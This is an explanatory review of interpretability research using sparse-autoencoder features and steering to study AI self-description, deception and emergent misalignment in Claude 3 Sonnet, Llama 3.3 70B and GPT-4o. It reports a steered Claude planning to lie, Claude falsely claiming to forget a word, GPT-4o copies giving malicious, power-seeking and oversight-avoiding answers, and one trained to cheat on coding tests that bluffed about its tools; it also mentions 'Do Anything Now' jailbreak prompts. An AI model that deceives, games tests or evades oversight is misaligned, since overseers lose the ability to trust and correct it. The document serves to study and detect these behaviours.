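One claim that Templeton and colleagues left for future study is that Claude's self-image contains traces of violent fictional AIs. Supporting it would require evidence that the threat feature fires more when Claude is the subject than when Alexa is, and that changing the feature changes how Claude describes itself, but they reported neither result.

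The LessWrong essay *On the functional self of LLMs* opens with their list and treats it as a hint that models have a lasting character that differs from the assistant role. The filter weakens that inference because it had already removed whatever the model represents whenever it acts as an assistant. A footnote in the essay also reports that the author's preliminary attempts to reproduce the result on much simpler models with public SAEs failed. This could mean that the result is fragile, or that small models don't have the relevant features.

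### The assistant feature

Templeton and colleagues speculated that one of the features that fire on nearly every prompt in the chat format plays a large part in representing Claude's assistant persona. They tested this by steering.

Most of the passages shown for this feature are scripts or transcripts in which a name and a colon introduce each speaker. They include a job interview and lines spoken by a game character, a host and a secretary. Another passage is a sentence about a human assistant staring at a book. The paper labels the feature "Dialogue speakers / assistants" above these passages and "AI Assistant" in the steering experiment, although none of the passages is clearly about AI. A separate feature for chatbots fires on people asking Alexa whether it is happy.

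Without steering, Claude 3 Sonnet answered "Who are you?" with a paragraph describing itself as an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. When the team clamped the assistant feature to minus two times its maximum, the model answered only, "I am a person who is here to help you."

The printed answer only partly supports Templeton and colleagues' claim that the model drops its assistant persona here and answers in a more human-like way. The model no longer mentions being an AI, but it still offers to help. One short answer is also weak evidence about a persona.

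The direction of the change is believable, though, because language models easily slip into describing themselves as human. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Šekrst asked the post-trained OLMo 2 for a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong. Šekrst also found that post-trained models lose most of their trained self-description when the researcher leaves out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. People wrote most of the text these models learned from, so the models naturally fall back on a human speaker. Suppressing the assistant feature may have roughly the same effect as removing the markers, because both take away the model's main cue that the speaker is an AI.

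### Llama 3.3 70B and its public SAE

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders can run similar ones on Llama 3.3 70B because Meta has published its weights. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained an SAE on layer 50 of Llama, with about 121 features active on an average token. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) describes the SAE and the steering service that Goodfire built on it. Goodfire then released the SAE for anyone to download.

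Goodfire trained this SAE only on chat data from the internet, which was missing from the training data for Anthropic's SAE. It can therefore learn features for things that happen mostly in conversations with chatbots, such as a user telling the model to play a character. However, Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from its service because they were harmful or dead. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime.

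In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used the service to study what Llama writes about its own consciousness. They steered features for deception and role-play. If a model's statements about itself depend on such features, researchers have a reason to examine the features before trusting the statements.

### How the experiment worked

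Berg and colleagues began with seven commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which they could prompt but not steer. They prompted each model to "focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They didn't mention consciousness and avoided the word "you". After the model had continued for a while, they asked what the direct subjective experience was, if there was any, and another language model judged whether the answer reported one.

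Each of the seven models went through 50 trials. After the focus prompt, they reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of them almost never did so after any of three control prompts, which asked for a history of Rome, asked for ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the question. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial even when the question came with no opening.

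The team then gave Llama the same focus prompt, followed by "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and a request for an honest, direct answer. While Llama wrote, they steered features they had picked by label, including "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

They steered single features at strengths between −0.6 and +0.6 on Goodfire's scale, which differs from Anthropic's multiples of a feature's maximum. In another test, they steered two to four of the features together, chosen at random for each trial. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they inhibited the features, and in 16% of 50 when they amplified them.

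This is the opposite of what one would expect if Llama were merely playing a conscious being to please the user, since more role-play should then have produced more claims of consciousness. Berg and colleagues concluded that the result, taken at face value, implies that Llama may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

### What the deception labels mean

The conclusion depends on the features doing what their labels suggest. Steering a deception feature could make Llama deceive, but it could also make Llama write about deception, and the amplified answers look a lot like the second. In one, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". If steering adds the topic of fakery to Llama's activity, Llama would naturally describe its own awareness as fake, without lying. One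 amplified answer also attributed the denial to training, which a model that was lying would be unlikely to volunteer.

To address doubts about the labels, Berg and colleagues steered the same features while Llama answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Llama answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features inhibited and 20% with them amplified. It was more truthful with the features inhibited in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. They suggest that the features may belong to a general axis of honesty.

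That comparison is between two steered models, so it shows that one was less accurate than the other, but not that inhibition made Llama more truthful than it normally is. Amplification may also have damaged the model rather than made it dishonest. When McGrath and colleagues steered Llama towards talking like a pirate and asked about the Andromeda galaxy, it got the galaxy's size wrong at a strength of 0.6 and many facts wrong at 1. Berg and colleagues stayed at or below 0.6 for each feature, but they steered up to four features at once.

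None of the published controls steers an equal number of unrelated features; they change only the prompt or the topic. It's therefore hard to know how much of the effect any equally strong steering would produce. The paper also doesn't report whether the features it steered were active when an unsteered Llama denied being conscious. If the denials are role-play, the role-play features should be active at that point. The SAE is now public, so someone could check this.

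### Whether inhibition removes a trained denial

Developers train many models to deny that they are conscious. Perhaps inhibiting the features removes the effect of this training, and the claims of experience come from the human writing the models learned from.

There is good evidence that the denials come from post-training. Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in several collections of training text. It didn't appear in The Pile. In the pretraining collection Šekrst used for OLMo 2, it appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the much smaller set of example conversations used to turn that model into an assistant, it appeared roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion. Šekrst also cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects.

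Berg and colleagues answer the objection with two sets of controls. They steered the same features after each of the three control prompts, and Llama never reported an experience, with steering in either direction. If inhibition switched off the trained denial in general, Llama should have said yes at least sometimes when asked without the focus prompt. They also tried prompts on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm themes, which safety training discourages too. Inhibiting the features did not make the answers more extreme, and the averages under inhibition ranged from 1.00 to 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

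The second control rules out a single switch for all of a model's safety training, but a developer could easily have trained the denial of consciousness separately from the refusal to write violent text. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't exclude a partial effect of this kind. They report no systematic change in the political and toxic results, although the average for toxic content rose from 1.00 under inhibition to 2.05 under amplification.

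The first control is the stronger one, but it also poses a problem for Berg and colleagues' own interpretation. If inhibition made Llama honest, and an honest Llama represented itself as conscious, it should also have said so without the focus prompt. They can reply that the focus prompt creates the state that Llama then reports. A more mundane possibility is that the prompt leads Llama to write in the voice of someone meditating, who would say yes when asked "are you conscious?" Answers under inhibition, such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", are certainly in that voice.

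Berg and colleagues raise a version of this objection. A model could reproduce first-person language from human authors without representing it as a performance, in which case features for role-play would not activate. Šekrst thinks this is what happens. But Šekrst also applies the objection to the model's denials, arguing that if training produced them, they are no better evidence about its inner life than its claims are.

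Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, approached the question without steering. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect whether the model represents "yes" as the true answer to a question, even when it outputs "no". They tested their best classifier on cases where models denied knowing things they very likely did know, such as how certain frauds work, and it indicated that the models represented "yes" as the true answer. On questions about the models' own sentience, its results mostly matched the models' denials.

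They also tried a prompt similar to the one Berg and colleagues used. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the steered model, the average probability of "yes" to questions about its own sentience rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the classifier's estimate rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. So, at least by this measure, the prompt changed the model's answers about itself much more than what it represented as true.

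The same experiment suggests that the prompt may confuse the model more generally. Llama's probability of "yes" when asked whether *humans* are sentient fell from 0.96 to 0.62. A few lines about focusing on focus seem unlikely to have given Llama real doubts about human consciousness. Much of the shift in both cases could be answers moving towards 0.5.

Kaiser and Enderby suggest one way to reconcile the two studies. Inhibiting deception features may move Llama into a state in which it represents itself as sentient, rather than stop it from lying, because it may not have been lying. They propose running the classifiers during steering to help distinguish between these explanations.

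For now, the steering result is good evidence against one specific explanation, that Llama claims to be conscious because it is playing a role that these features represent. *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a 2026 survey that grew out of a talk by Berg, reaches nearly the same conclusion and adds that inhibition may merely bring out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model learned from people. The result is weak evidence that the denials are lies.

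### Features for dangerous AI in newer models

Very little has been published on whether features for dangerous AI activate while a newer model describes itself. The 2026 survey covers a good deal of research on what models report about themselves, but none of the studies it describes measures features for takeover, hostile machines or hidden aims.

The closest studies deal with other features. The survey describes forthcoming work in which Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B talk to each other. Amplifying features for sincerity, but not those for flattery or agreeableness, led the copies into rapturous exchanges about their own consciousness, which Claude models had produced without steering. The survey also reports that when researchers at Anthropic removed a set of internal representations while a model was writing vividly about its own experience, the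 writing became less vivid. The same removal had just as strong an effect when the model was narrating someone else's experience, so the representations don't seem to be specific to the model's view of itself.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) bears more directly on how to tell a model's own voice from a character's. It compares SAE features when a model answers as the assistant, plays an assigned persona, or writes a character in a story. The assistant and the role-play personas shared a core set of features that the story characters lacked. If other models show the same pattern, researchers could check whether a feature for menacing AI fires together with that core. If it does, that would be better evidence that the model is applying the concept to the role it is speaking in, rather than just telling a story about robots.

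Someone could now run the four questions on Llama with better controls. Neuronpedia lets users look up which features of Goodfire's SAE fire most strongly on a prompt they write.

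## Steering Claude 3 Sonnet towards secrecy and honesty

Templeton and colleagues ran two steering experiments on deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one, they steered the model into planning a lie. In the other, they got it to correct a false statement that it reliably makes without steering. The false statement is the more useful case because, unlike the planned lie, it wasn't caused by steering.

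### A plan to lie

For the planned lie, the team used the feature for secrecy or discreetness, which fires on text about black-ops teams and pseudonymous donations. They clamped it to five times its maximum activation and had Claude write out its reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. There, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

This is decent evidence for the label. The activating text is about other people's secrets, but the steered model wrote about its own conduct, so strong steering along the same direction can affect both what Claude writes about and what it plans to do. The mechanism may be simple, though. Steering makes words about concealment more likely, and text in a scratchpad is usually a first-person plan, so steering could produce a first-person plan to conceal something even if Claude had no aim of its own to hide.

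The steered model also wrote its plan where the researchers could read it, which a model seriously trying to deceive them would presumably avoid. Nobody doubted that Claude could write such a plan. Templeton and colleagues noted that models are well known to misbehave when someone jailbreaks them or when their safety training is inadequate. Their example adds that steering along this particular direction, at this strength, can produce the plan on the one prompt they showed.

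### The word Claude claimed to forget

In the other experiment, the team asked Claude to "forget" a word. Claude said it had, but a language model can't forget a word on request, because the word is still in the conversation and the model can use it when generating every later token.

Whether this counts as a lie is debatable. Claude may just have been going along with the request, as a juror told to disregard a remark may nod without forgetting it. It may also not have represented its claim as false. Classifiers like those Kaiser and Enderby trained could help settle this, but Templeton and colleagues had no such test and described the answers as untruthful.

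"Scaling Monosemanticity" examines the features active just before Claude's final answer, including one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. This feature activates on text such as a sentence about a man in "a terrible quandary". When it was clamped to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word it had been asked to forget and explained that it could not actually forget information. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also made Claude answer truthfully.

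The conflict feature was already active when Claude was about to make the false claim, and strengthening it led Claude to tell the truth, so the feature probably wasn't causing the falsehood. It may have reflected a mismatch between the request and what Claude could do, and strengthening it may have given that mismatch more influence on the answer. Alternatively, because text about dilemmas often leads to second thoughts and admissions, strengthening the feature might make Claude more likely to back down on almost any prompt.

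Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could inhibit the conflict feature and see whether Claude still makes the false claim. They could also strengthen the conflict feature or the honesty feature after a request that Claude *can* carry out, such as answering in French, and check whether it falsely says it can't. An honesty feature might produce false confessions, just as the code-error feature made Claude report a bug in a correct program.

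The team found the conflict feature by looking through a list of active features, which has up to about 300 entries on an average token. Someone reading that many labels will often find one that seems to explain the behavior. The steering result makes the choice more credible, but it would be more convincing if the team had also steered other active features and found that Claude kept up its false claim.

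Still, Templeton and colleagues say they would not have predicted that a feature for internal conflict would be active here. A monitor that tracked only features labelled "deception" might have missed it, and a researcher who collected examples of lying in advance would probably not have included dilemmas.

### Forcing a feature and ordinary use

Templeton and colleagues did not report inhibiting a feature while Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten the word, which would be a stronger test of causation. They also did not report whether the secrecy feature was active in that conversation.

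Both results also came from setting features to values outside the range observed in ordinary text, and the strength the team needed varied by feature. The secrecy feature was set to five times the highest value it reached in the sample, so the plan to lie is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

A feature's ordinary role can be very different from what its label suggests. The team asked Claude how to make methamphetamine and estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot" in its refusal. The largest contribution came from a feature that is active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. This feature seems to have helped Claude refuse, although its activating text makes it look like a feature for harmful behaviour. Similarly, a feature for deception might help a model recognise a scam or decline to write one.

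Templeton and colleagues noted that they could be misled because a feature's effects might differ from what its activating text suggests, though they had seen no evidence of this at the time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a study published soon afterwards, in 2024, by Durmus and colleagues at the same company, Anthropic. It found a mismatch between the contexts that activate a feature and the behaviour that steering it produces. It also found that steering had side effects, and that the model's abilities got worse outside a "sweet spot" of steering strength. Anthropic later found that, in a 2026 model, steering could even suppress the behaviour a feature was named for.

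### Vectors built from one or two examples

An SAE with a million features is an expensive way to find a direction for secrecy. A much cheaper way is to take a text that contains the concept and one that doesn't, record the model's activity on each, and subtract. With several examples, one subtracts the averages:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{+} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{-}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{v}$$

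Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{-}$ are the average activities on texts with and without the concept. The result, $\mathbf{v}$, is a steering vector, and $s$ sets how strongly the researcher adds it to the model's activity $\mathbf{x}$.

Templeton and colleagues tested this on seven concepts where feature steering had worked and one or two examples had been enough to find the feature. They built each vector from the middle layer's activity at the last token of the examples, usually the same ones they had used to find the feature. They then adjusted $s$ by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the model wrote nonsense, until they had narrowed it to within 0.1.

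For two of the seven concepts, gender bias and agreement, the vector worked about as well as the feature. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature worked. The team also looked at the passages that most strongly activated the vectors' directions, as they would for a feature, but could not interpret any of the directions.

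The researchers cautioned that their search over steering strengths was not systematic and that they judged the outputs by eye. They added that in most applications a researcher can collect more than two examples, and that vectors built from more data might work as well as features or better. They saw the main value of features as probably being to reveal directions nobody had thought to look for.

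Another problem is that the team compared the two methods only on concepts where feature steering had already succeeded, so a vector could at best tie. A fair test would also include concepts where feature steering had failed.

The five failures also make it unlikely that the secrecy feature's effect is just odd behaviour that any strong push would cause, and that researchers then read as secrecy. The team pushed Claude in a direction taken from examples of secrecy, at many strengths, and did not get secretive behaviour.

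### Larger tests of SAE steering

The demonstrations on Claude were a handful of successes, so they don't show how often steering a feature works. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AxBench* on two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers in each model, they drew 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia. They then tried to make the model include each concept in its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions.

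Another language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept was present ($c$), whether the answer addressed the instruction ($i$) and whether the text was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any grade of 0 scores 0. A method therefore scores poorly if it adds the concept but ruins the rest of the answer. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

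They also tested detection, which is how well each method can tell text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Vector from a difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
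| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer with all three grades at 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the answers steered with a feature got a zero for the concept, the instruction or the fluency. If steering with features in Claude 3 Sonnet failed anywhere near this often, a few good demonstrations would be easy to find and would be weak evidence that the next feature someone tried would work.

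The simple vectors did somewhat better than the SAE features here, winning 58.7% of head-to-head comparisons with ties split evenly. Wu and colleagues built each vector from 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. This result fits Templeton and colleagues' caveat that vectors might catch up if given more data. But the two studies used different models and concepts, and neither method worked well here.

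Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor result partly to the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen got their better results in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing those labels. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags, such as "baseball", that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. SAE steering still worked less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled damage*" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

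It is also much easier to check whether a model mentions baseball than whether it is being honest. None of these scores measures whether a feature for deception makes a model deceive, so they are relevant to the Claude experiments only as evidence about the method in general.

### Features that recognise a concept and features that produce it

The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone who wants to use features against deception. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose features, instead of relying on the features' own labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering got slightly worse. Features that were better at recognising a concept were evidently not better at producing it.

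Arad, Mueller and Belinkov examined this difference in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures the text the model reads, and an output score, for its effect on what the model writes. Features rarely scored high on both. A label drawn from the text that activates a feature is therefore evidence only about the input side. Arad and colleagues recommend selecting features for steering by their output scores.

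It is less clear how much this selection helps. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same output score as one of their filters and found that dropping it made only a modest difference. Steering with more features doesn't reliably improve results either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of ranking features and steered with increasing numbers of the top-ranked ones. Results didn't improve steadily under any of the rankings as features were added, probably because features with little effect, or the opposite effect, began to outweigh the useful ones.

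The team found that Claude's secrecy feature fires on text about secrecy and that steering it produces a secretive plan. If the pattern in smaller models holds for Claude, only a minority of features both fire on a concept and produce matching behaviour when steered, so it would be risky to assume that the many scheming features in the catalogue without published steering results would do the same.

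### Side effects and hidden damage

A feature's label can also fit at one steering strength and fail at another. For example, strong steering towards the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen3-1.7B removed the disclaimers. From this and similar cases, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a label based on activating text describes when a feature fires, and that a single steering run at one strength is not enough to show what the feature causes. Both of Claude's deception results come from single runs at one strength.

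They also pushed the model equally hard in random directions, a control that the experiments on Claude lacked. Inhibiting three Qwen features together had left recipes and repair instructions full of placeholder text. A strict automatic check found this damage in 7 of 72 answers, or about 10%. With random pushes that distorted the model's activity by the same amount, it found the damage in 6 of 2,400 answers, or 0.25%. So the kind of damage depended on the direction of the push as well as its size. This makes it slightly more plausible that the specific effects seen in Claude came from specific features.

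However, the random pushes reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The usual automatic checks for broken text look for loops and odd lengths, so they can miss this harm completely. In some settings, they detected no broken answers even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Templeton and colleagues could easily see that Claude was broken when it repeated one token forever, but milder damage at two or five times a feature's maximum would be harder to notice, especially in a single answer.

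Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether researchers can tell in advance which features will steer cleanly. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured two things. One was stability, meaning whether a feature has the same kind of effect in different contexts:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(\Delta_i,\ \bar{\Delta}\right)\right|$$

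Here, $\Delta_i$ is the change that steering makes to the model's scores for all possible next tokens in context $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change over all $n$ contexts. A value of 1 means the effect always lies along the same line. The other measure was collateral spread, the number of features in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the next token.

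Duan then tried to predict both from facts available before any steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is with similar features and which features tend to fire with it. These predictions beat ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature fires, although the advantage was weaker in Gemma. As a practical test, Duan used new text to compare features the method had rated clean with ones it had rated messy. In GPT-2-small, the clean features were more stable and had less collateral spread, meaning they disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia, they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama only on collateral spread. In Gemma, they were partially better, again only on collateral spread.

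The facts that predicted best differed from model to model, so a researcher would have to repeat the measurements for each new model before relying on them. Duan also steered weakly, adding a feature's direction only at the last token of a Wikipedia passage. The steering that made Claude plan a lie was applied at every token and set the feature to five times its maximum. Nobody has shown that Duan's predictions hold for steering that strong.

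## GPT-4o trained on bad advice: features for misaligned characters

Researchers had to force a feature far above its usual values to get bad behaviour out of Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used a small amount of extra training to make GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, misbehave without any steering. They could then look for the features responsible and try turning them down.

Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o (given it a short extra round of training) earlier in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. They discovered that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including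 health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. One subtly wrong answer tells someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take a daily aspirin beforehand.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

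The team asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and had another model grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power alone did not count. Copies trained on bad maths, science, health or car advice gave misaligned answers 56% to 71% of the time, and a copy trained on insecure code did so 20% of the time. The original model and the copies trained on correct answers gave none.

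### Model diffing: from two million features to ten

The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model (GPT-4o before post-training), because they expected the concepts that explain the effect to have formed during pretraining. The SAE was not trained on activations from a misaligned copy, so any feature it found in one was probably present in some form before the training on bad advice. It would also have missed anything entirely new that this training created.

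They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on the evaluation questions and average each feature's activation over the tokens.
2. Subtract the average before fine-tuning from the average after it, and rank the features by the difference. Feature #1 rose most, feature #2 second most, and so on.
3. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original GPT-4o with each of them.
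4. Keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned answers, look for the best steering strength for each, and select the strongest ten.
5. Read the texts that activate those ten.

The team ranked features by their average rise in activation across nine fine-tuned copies of the model, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. To steer the model, they added a feature's direction at every token and measured the strength as a fraction of the typical norm of that layer's activations. They started with a strength of 0.4, then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for the best 40 features and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

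Steering was essential, because none of the nine features that rose most made the final ten. A team that only ranked features by how much they rose and read their labels would have started with the wrong ones.

### Villains, sarcasm and fan fiction

The table lists the ten features with the rate of misaligned answers when the team added each one to the original GPT-4o.

| Feature | Activating text | Misaligned answers |
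|---|---|---|
| #10 Toxic persona | Toxic speech, often quoted from unpleasant characters | 57% |
| #89 Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes | 43% |
| #31 Sarcasm and satire | Reports of other people's sarcasm | 38% |
| #55 Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter | 23% |
| #340 "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 15% |
| #274 Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises | 9% |
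| #401 Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres | 8% |
| #249 Understatement | Stories that play down what happens | 7% |
| #269 Scathing review | Snide reviews of shows and experiences | 6% |
| #573 First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | 6% |

None of the feature labels mentions AI. Only the toxic persona feature is about villains, and the villains in its printed web examples are people. Six others concern sarcasm, some only loosely, and the remaining three concern fiction or narration in general.

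GPT-4o presumably has features for hostile AI, as Claude 3 Sonnet does, but none was among the ten that best produced misaligned answers. This is some evidence against the idea that a misbehaving model draws mainly on stories about evil machines. The choice of questions may partly explain the result. Many of the 44 questions are everyday requests, such as help with a hangover, and questions about an AI's own plans might have revealed other features.

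The toxic persona feature fires strongly on a secretly recorded conversation in which German airmen laugh about bombing raids. It also fires on a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction whose speaker plans to trap Harry into marriage, and on a story in which a man presents his four-step system for seducing women. OpenAI captions these passages "Nazi war criminal", "Fiction villain" and "Misogynist".

From these passages alone, "offensive talk" would be as good a label as "toxic persona". Jailbreak prompts provide better evidence for a persona. Some tell the model to become a character without rules, such as "Do Anything Now", while others disguise a harmful request as something like historical research. Wang and colleagues had a model sort 15,000 jailbreak prompts into these two types. Given one random prompt of each type, the feature's peak activation is higher on the character prompt about 93%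 of the time. So the feature seems to respond more to instructions to become a bad character than to harmful requests in general. Of the text that activates the feature, these character prompts also come closest to describing an AI character, since "Do Anything Now" is a version of ChatGPT that ignores its rules.

The sarcastic-advice feature fires on a mock yoga class that tells readers to land on their necks, and on a guide for executives who want a hostile workplace. These texts resemble the training data, which also consists of bad advice given confidently. The label for #55 fits its examples less well. One of the strongest is an email in which a designer sarcastically offers free pie charts to a client who hasn't paid.

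### Adding and removing the toxic persona

Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o write like a cartoon villain. When offered one wish, it responded with a wish for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". OpenAI called this kind of steering a "blunt instrument" because, at the strengths needed, answers sometimes broke off or stopped making sense.

The team also tested the steered model on a larger set of questions, sorted by type of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature did not always have the strongest effect. It raised the rate of power-seeking answers from 0% to 68%, but the feature for sarcasm and satire raised it to 78%. On questions about avoiding oversight, the feature for sarcasm in fiction had the largest effect, at 65%, compared with 31% for the toxic persona. The grader for the main misalignment score had instructions to count a harmful answer as harmful even if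 it seemed to be a joke. If the grading here was similar, some of these answers may be dark humour, so the results don't establish that sarcasm makes a model seek power.

The toxic persona feature also doesn't explain everything that bad advice does to GPT-4o. Copies trained on bad advice got facts wrong on 61% to 92% of the relevant questions, but the original model with this feature added got none wrong. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned copy.

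Steering against the toxic persona feature is the more informative experiment, because the misbehaviour came from training and not from steering. It made misaligned answers less common in the misaligned copies. They almost disappeared in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering against each of the ten features could reduce misalignment.

This is stronger evidence of causation than anything from the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments. Its main weakness is the strength of the steering. Wang and colleagues steered as strongly as they could while keeping the answers coherent, rather than just enough to cancel the rise from fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the misbehaviour the feature causes at its ordinary level. Perhaps steering hard enough away from villainy would improve almost any model's answers.

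Choosing the ten highest-scoring features from 1,000 also inflates their scores a little. This hardly matters for a score of 57% when the original model scored zero, but it might matter for the features that scored 6%.

### A warning sign, and a quick repair

The toxic persona feature rose more in every copy trained on wrong answers than in any copy trained on correct ones, so the size of the rise perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the ordinary ones. This includes the copies trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used to rank the features.

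The feature also became more active before the model's behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues trained models on correct and incorrect answers mixed in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the feature was already clearly more active, though the models' answers showed no misalignment.

A similar gap appeared in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. It scored zero for misalignment, yet the toxic persona was more active than in a comparison copy trained on honest solutions. The cheating copy was also more deceptive on other tests. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. A feature for deception, which fires on conversations where one character lies to another, also became more active in this copy. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the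 model bluff about tools more often, whereas adding the toxic persona did not. A feature for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on how often the model removed safety checks.

The toxic persona feature misses some cases, though. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some copies gave a mixture of garbled and nasty replies while the feature stayed fairly weak. They think this is a different phenomenon, because it nearly disappeared when they counted only copies that were still coherent. That may well be right, but it means the perfect separation holds for models made bad in one particular way, with data that GPT-4o wrote itself.

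Further training on very little data reversed the misalignment. One copy trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, the rate was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5% after 35 steps of four examples each.

Retraining on good health advice seems to have corrected the model's behaviour more fully than the internal causes of that behaviour. The toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues cautioned that other kinds of misalignment might be harder to remove.

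### The assistant features that faded

The original study focused on features that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Its author, Tom Dupré la Tour, steered the misaligned copies towards each feature to test whether restoring it improved their answers.

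Most of the ten features that worked best are about answering questions or giving advice. They activate on text such as planning advice, encouragement from peers and the start of answers on question-and-answer pages. A few are odder, such as one for sad news and one for quotations in official announcements.

The feature that lost the most activity, numbered #−1, was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned copy. In web text, it fires on consumer guides and other instructional writing, which reminded Dupré la Tour of ChatGPT's usual tone. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it fires more strongly than any other feature in the SAE. He called it the "assistant persona" feature.

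Inhibiting these features in the original GPT-4o rarely made it malicious. Inhibiting #−1 made its answers whimsical and abstract. The effect was somewhat similar when Templeton and colleagues inhibited Claude 3 Sonnet's assistant feature and the model described itself as a person. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that cause misalignment, such as the toxic persona, from features that protect against it.

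On this account, bad advice both strengthens a villainous character and weakens the usual assistant. This would explain the quick repair, since 120 good answers may be enough to bring the usual assistant back. The evidence that losing the assistant features contributes to misalignment is weaker than the evidence that restoring them helps. Pushing the model strongly towards the tone of a consumer guide could suppress the villainous character even if losing that tone did little to produce it.

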